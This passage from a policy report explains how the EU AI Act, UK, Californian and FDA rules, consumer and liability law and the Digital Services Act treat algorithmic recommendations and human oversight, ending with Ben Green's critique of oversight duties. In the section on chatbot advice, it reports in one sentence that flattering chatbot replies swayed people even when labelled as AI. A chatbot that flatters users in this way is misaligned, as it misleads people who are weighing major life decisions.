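### Which recommendations are high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education, public services and migration. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to read the list. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Commission published the draft in May and planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to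 Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

The table gives the draft position on some uses relevant to major life decisions. The examples come from the Commission's web page on education and its pages *Employment*, *Essential Services* and *Migration, asylum and border control management*.

| Use of the software | Draft position |
|---|---|
| Matching job seekers and vacancies for an agency's caseworkers | High-risk |
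| Ranking vacancies for a job seeker who alone sees the results | Not high-risk |
| Choosing which social media users see a job advertisement | High-risk |
| Assigning people to schools or colleges | High-risk |
| Ranking applicants for social housing | High-risk |
| Setting health or life insurance premiums from a risk assessment | High-risk |
| Matching people to public support services using anonymised data | Not high-risk |
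| Recommending a region for an accepted refugee | No example |

The first two rows could describe the same software. Article 14 will apply if the clerk's caseworker sees the ten vacancies, but not if the clerk uses the tool at home and only she sees the results. The European Commission reasons that the candidate starts and manages the second use, outside the employer's control and outside the recruitment process.

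A vacancy list that a public employment service emails to job seekers, as in the French experiments, does not clearly match either example. Only the job seeker sees the list, but she did not start the process. The Commission treats targeted job advertisements as high-risk because they affect which candidates learn about vacancies, and an emailed list does the same. The final guidelines would be more useful if they covered this case.

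Recruiters' tools are easier to classify. Software that searches a CV database and suggests candidates, as Jobindex's does, is high-risk under the draft even though recruiters can ignore the suggestions. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work, such as scheduling interviews. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so most personalised recommenders within the listed uses do not qualify.

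Recital 56 of the Act also covers systems that assess the appropriate level of education for a person and materially influence what education she can get. Software that advises a school on which track a pupil should enter would probably qualify. It is less clear whether a chart that a pupil consults before choosing where to apply would qualify.

Refugee placement is the most surprising omission. The four migration uses are lie detection, risk assessment, help in examining applications for asylum, visas or residence, and the detection or identification of people. The Dutch version of GeoMatch is used after a refugee has received a residence permit, so it does not obviously fit any of them. It also does not assess eligibility for housing or select people for a job. By contrast, the European Commission classifies software that assigns newly recruited teachers or doctors to public posts as high-risk.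 The examples are not exhaustive, so a regulator or court could still find that the Act covers GeoMatch, but COA could reasonably argue that Article 14 does not apply.

### Later deadlines

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. The July amendment postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. As of December 2026, Articles 14 and 26 are therefore not yet binding.

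Systems already in use have longer to comply. If a private job board introduces its software before December 2027, the rules will apply only once it makes a significant change to the design. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. It is less clear what counts as a significant change for a tool such as GeoMatch, which developers retrain regularly. Retraining on new data alone probably leaves the design intact, but giving the tool a new objective might not.

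### Three other tests of human involvement

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules that took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. The general prohibition is gone, and organisations may let software make significant decisions if they inform people and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

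California's privacy regulator defines human involvement more concretely. Its rules cover businesses that use software to replace, or substantially replace, human judgment in significant decisions about finance, housing, education, employment or healthcare. The rules do not cover public agencies. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses must give people advance notice, access to information about the decision and, with some exceptions, a right to opt out. Those already using such software have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

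An official who follows 97% of recommendations could therefore be judged differently in each place. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the main evidence would be how often the recommendation settles the outcome. In California, a reviewer at a business could follow 97% and still count as involved if she had studied other information each time. Showing this would require records of what she opened and considered, which adherence figures do not include. The British test leaves more to judgment and would be hard to apply to an officer who can check family ties but not job prospects.

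The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if the maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. Since 2016, the law has exempted some software that makes recommendations to health professionals, provided that they can independently review the basis for each recommendation and do not have to rely primarily on the recommendation itself. Software that advises patients or their carers does not qualify for this exemption. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA said it would not enforce device rules against some tools that give clinicians a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

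The American exemption thus depends on the professional's ability to check the advice, and a patient gets more protection because she usually lacks that ability. The EU's draft position on job advice does the opposite, imposing duties for the caseworker's tool but none for the tool that a job seeker uses alone. The American exemption requires only that a clinician be able to review the reasoning, and a doctor in a hurry might follow a well-explained recommendation without reading the explanation.

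### Advice to a person deciding alone

A chatbot's advice can fall outside all of these tests. When the clerk asks whether to resign, no institution decides anything about her, so Article 22 and its British and Californian counterparts do not apply. The FDA's rules depend on intended use, and a company can avoid them more easily if it does not offer its chatbot for diagnosis or treatment.

Under the draft guidelines on the AI Act, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude the high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing suggests otherwise. This could cover a chatbot that recruiters use to rank applicants, but it does little for the clerk, because helping a candidate choose a job is not a high-risk use.

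Most of the remaining rules concern honesty and safety. Chatbots must tell people that they are not talking to a human. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* lists this duty among those the July amendment did not postpone. Disclosure offers limited protection, since flattering replies swayed people just as much when researchers labelled them as AI. The Act also bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, but this ban would not cover ordinary bad advice.

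EU consumer law prohibits companies from misleading customers. If a chatbot recommended a poor investment fund because the fund's owner had paid for the mention, and the provider concealed this, the user would have a good case. Her case would be much weaker if the chatbot had simply made a mistake.

New EU product-liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They allow compensation for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property. An injury caused by a wrong dose that software recommended could qualify, but earnings lost by following its bad career advice would not. Even the injury claim is uncertain, because the rules exclude information as such, and courts will have to decide whether a wrong answer is information or a defect in the software.

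The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations. This requirement would cover many job boards that publish employers' advertisements. Very large platforms and search engines must also assess the risks they create, reduce them and undergo independent audits. The European Parliament and Council make those assessments the starting point for supervising AI built into such services. Such an audit could reveal that a chatbot gives women worse financial advice.

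None of these rules requires anyone to check advice before a person acts on it. Requiring a professional to approve every answer would poorly serve people who have no professional to turn to. Regulators could more realistically require providers to regularly test their advice on major decisions and publish the results.

### Can a duty of oversight make things worse?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. Green reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and compared their assumptions with research on how people use such tools. The policies assume that people can recognise and correct bad recommendations, but the research shows that they often cannot. A requirement for human oversight then gives officials and courts a reason to accept a faulty system that they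 might otherwise have rejected. It also shifts blame from the people who chose the system to the frontline worker who failed to catch its mistake.

The Indiana and Wisconsin rulings on risk scores in sentencing fit his argument, as does officers' failure to catch poor job matches in the Swiss trial.

Green proposes moving from human oversight to institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case before the agency could go ahead. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* recommends this approach for European policy too.

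Human oversight sometimes works, as it did when screeners in Allegheny County used the original records to spot faulty scores. This is a good reason to specify the conditions of oversight more carefully, and it is consistent with Green, who asks agencies to show that those conditions exist.

Accuracy is only one reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price distinguish several roles that person can play, including protecting people's dignity and making somebody accountable. A refugee may reasonably want an official to hear why she needs to live near her sister, even if the official is no better than the software at predicting employment. This justifies a hearing and a right to contest the placement, but not telling the public that the official will catch the software's errors.

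Defenders of the AI Act can also point out that Article 14 is one of several requirements, alongside rules on risk management, data quality and accuracy, and is aimed particularly at risks that remain after providers have met the others. Green's objection is weaker against the Act than against Article 22 or the Californian rules, because a human reviewer can take a decision outside the main protections of those laws but cannot change a system's classification under the Act.

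His proposal also has a weakness, because institutions can approve bad systems as readily as individuals can. COA went ahead with its GeoMatch pilot despite a warning about possible discrimination. To prevent this, the reviewing body would need the power to reject a system, and the agency would need evidence from a trial before seeking approval. Collecting that evidence could take three years, during which people would go without a tool that might have helped them.
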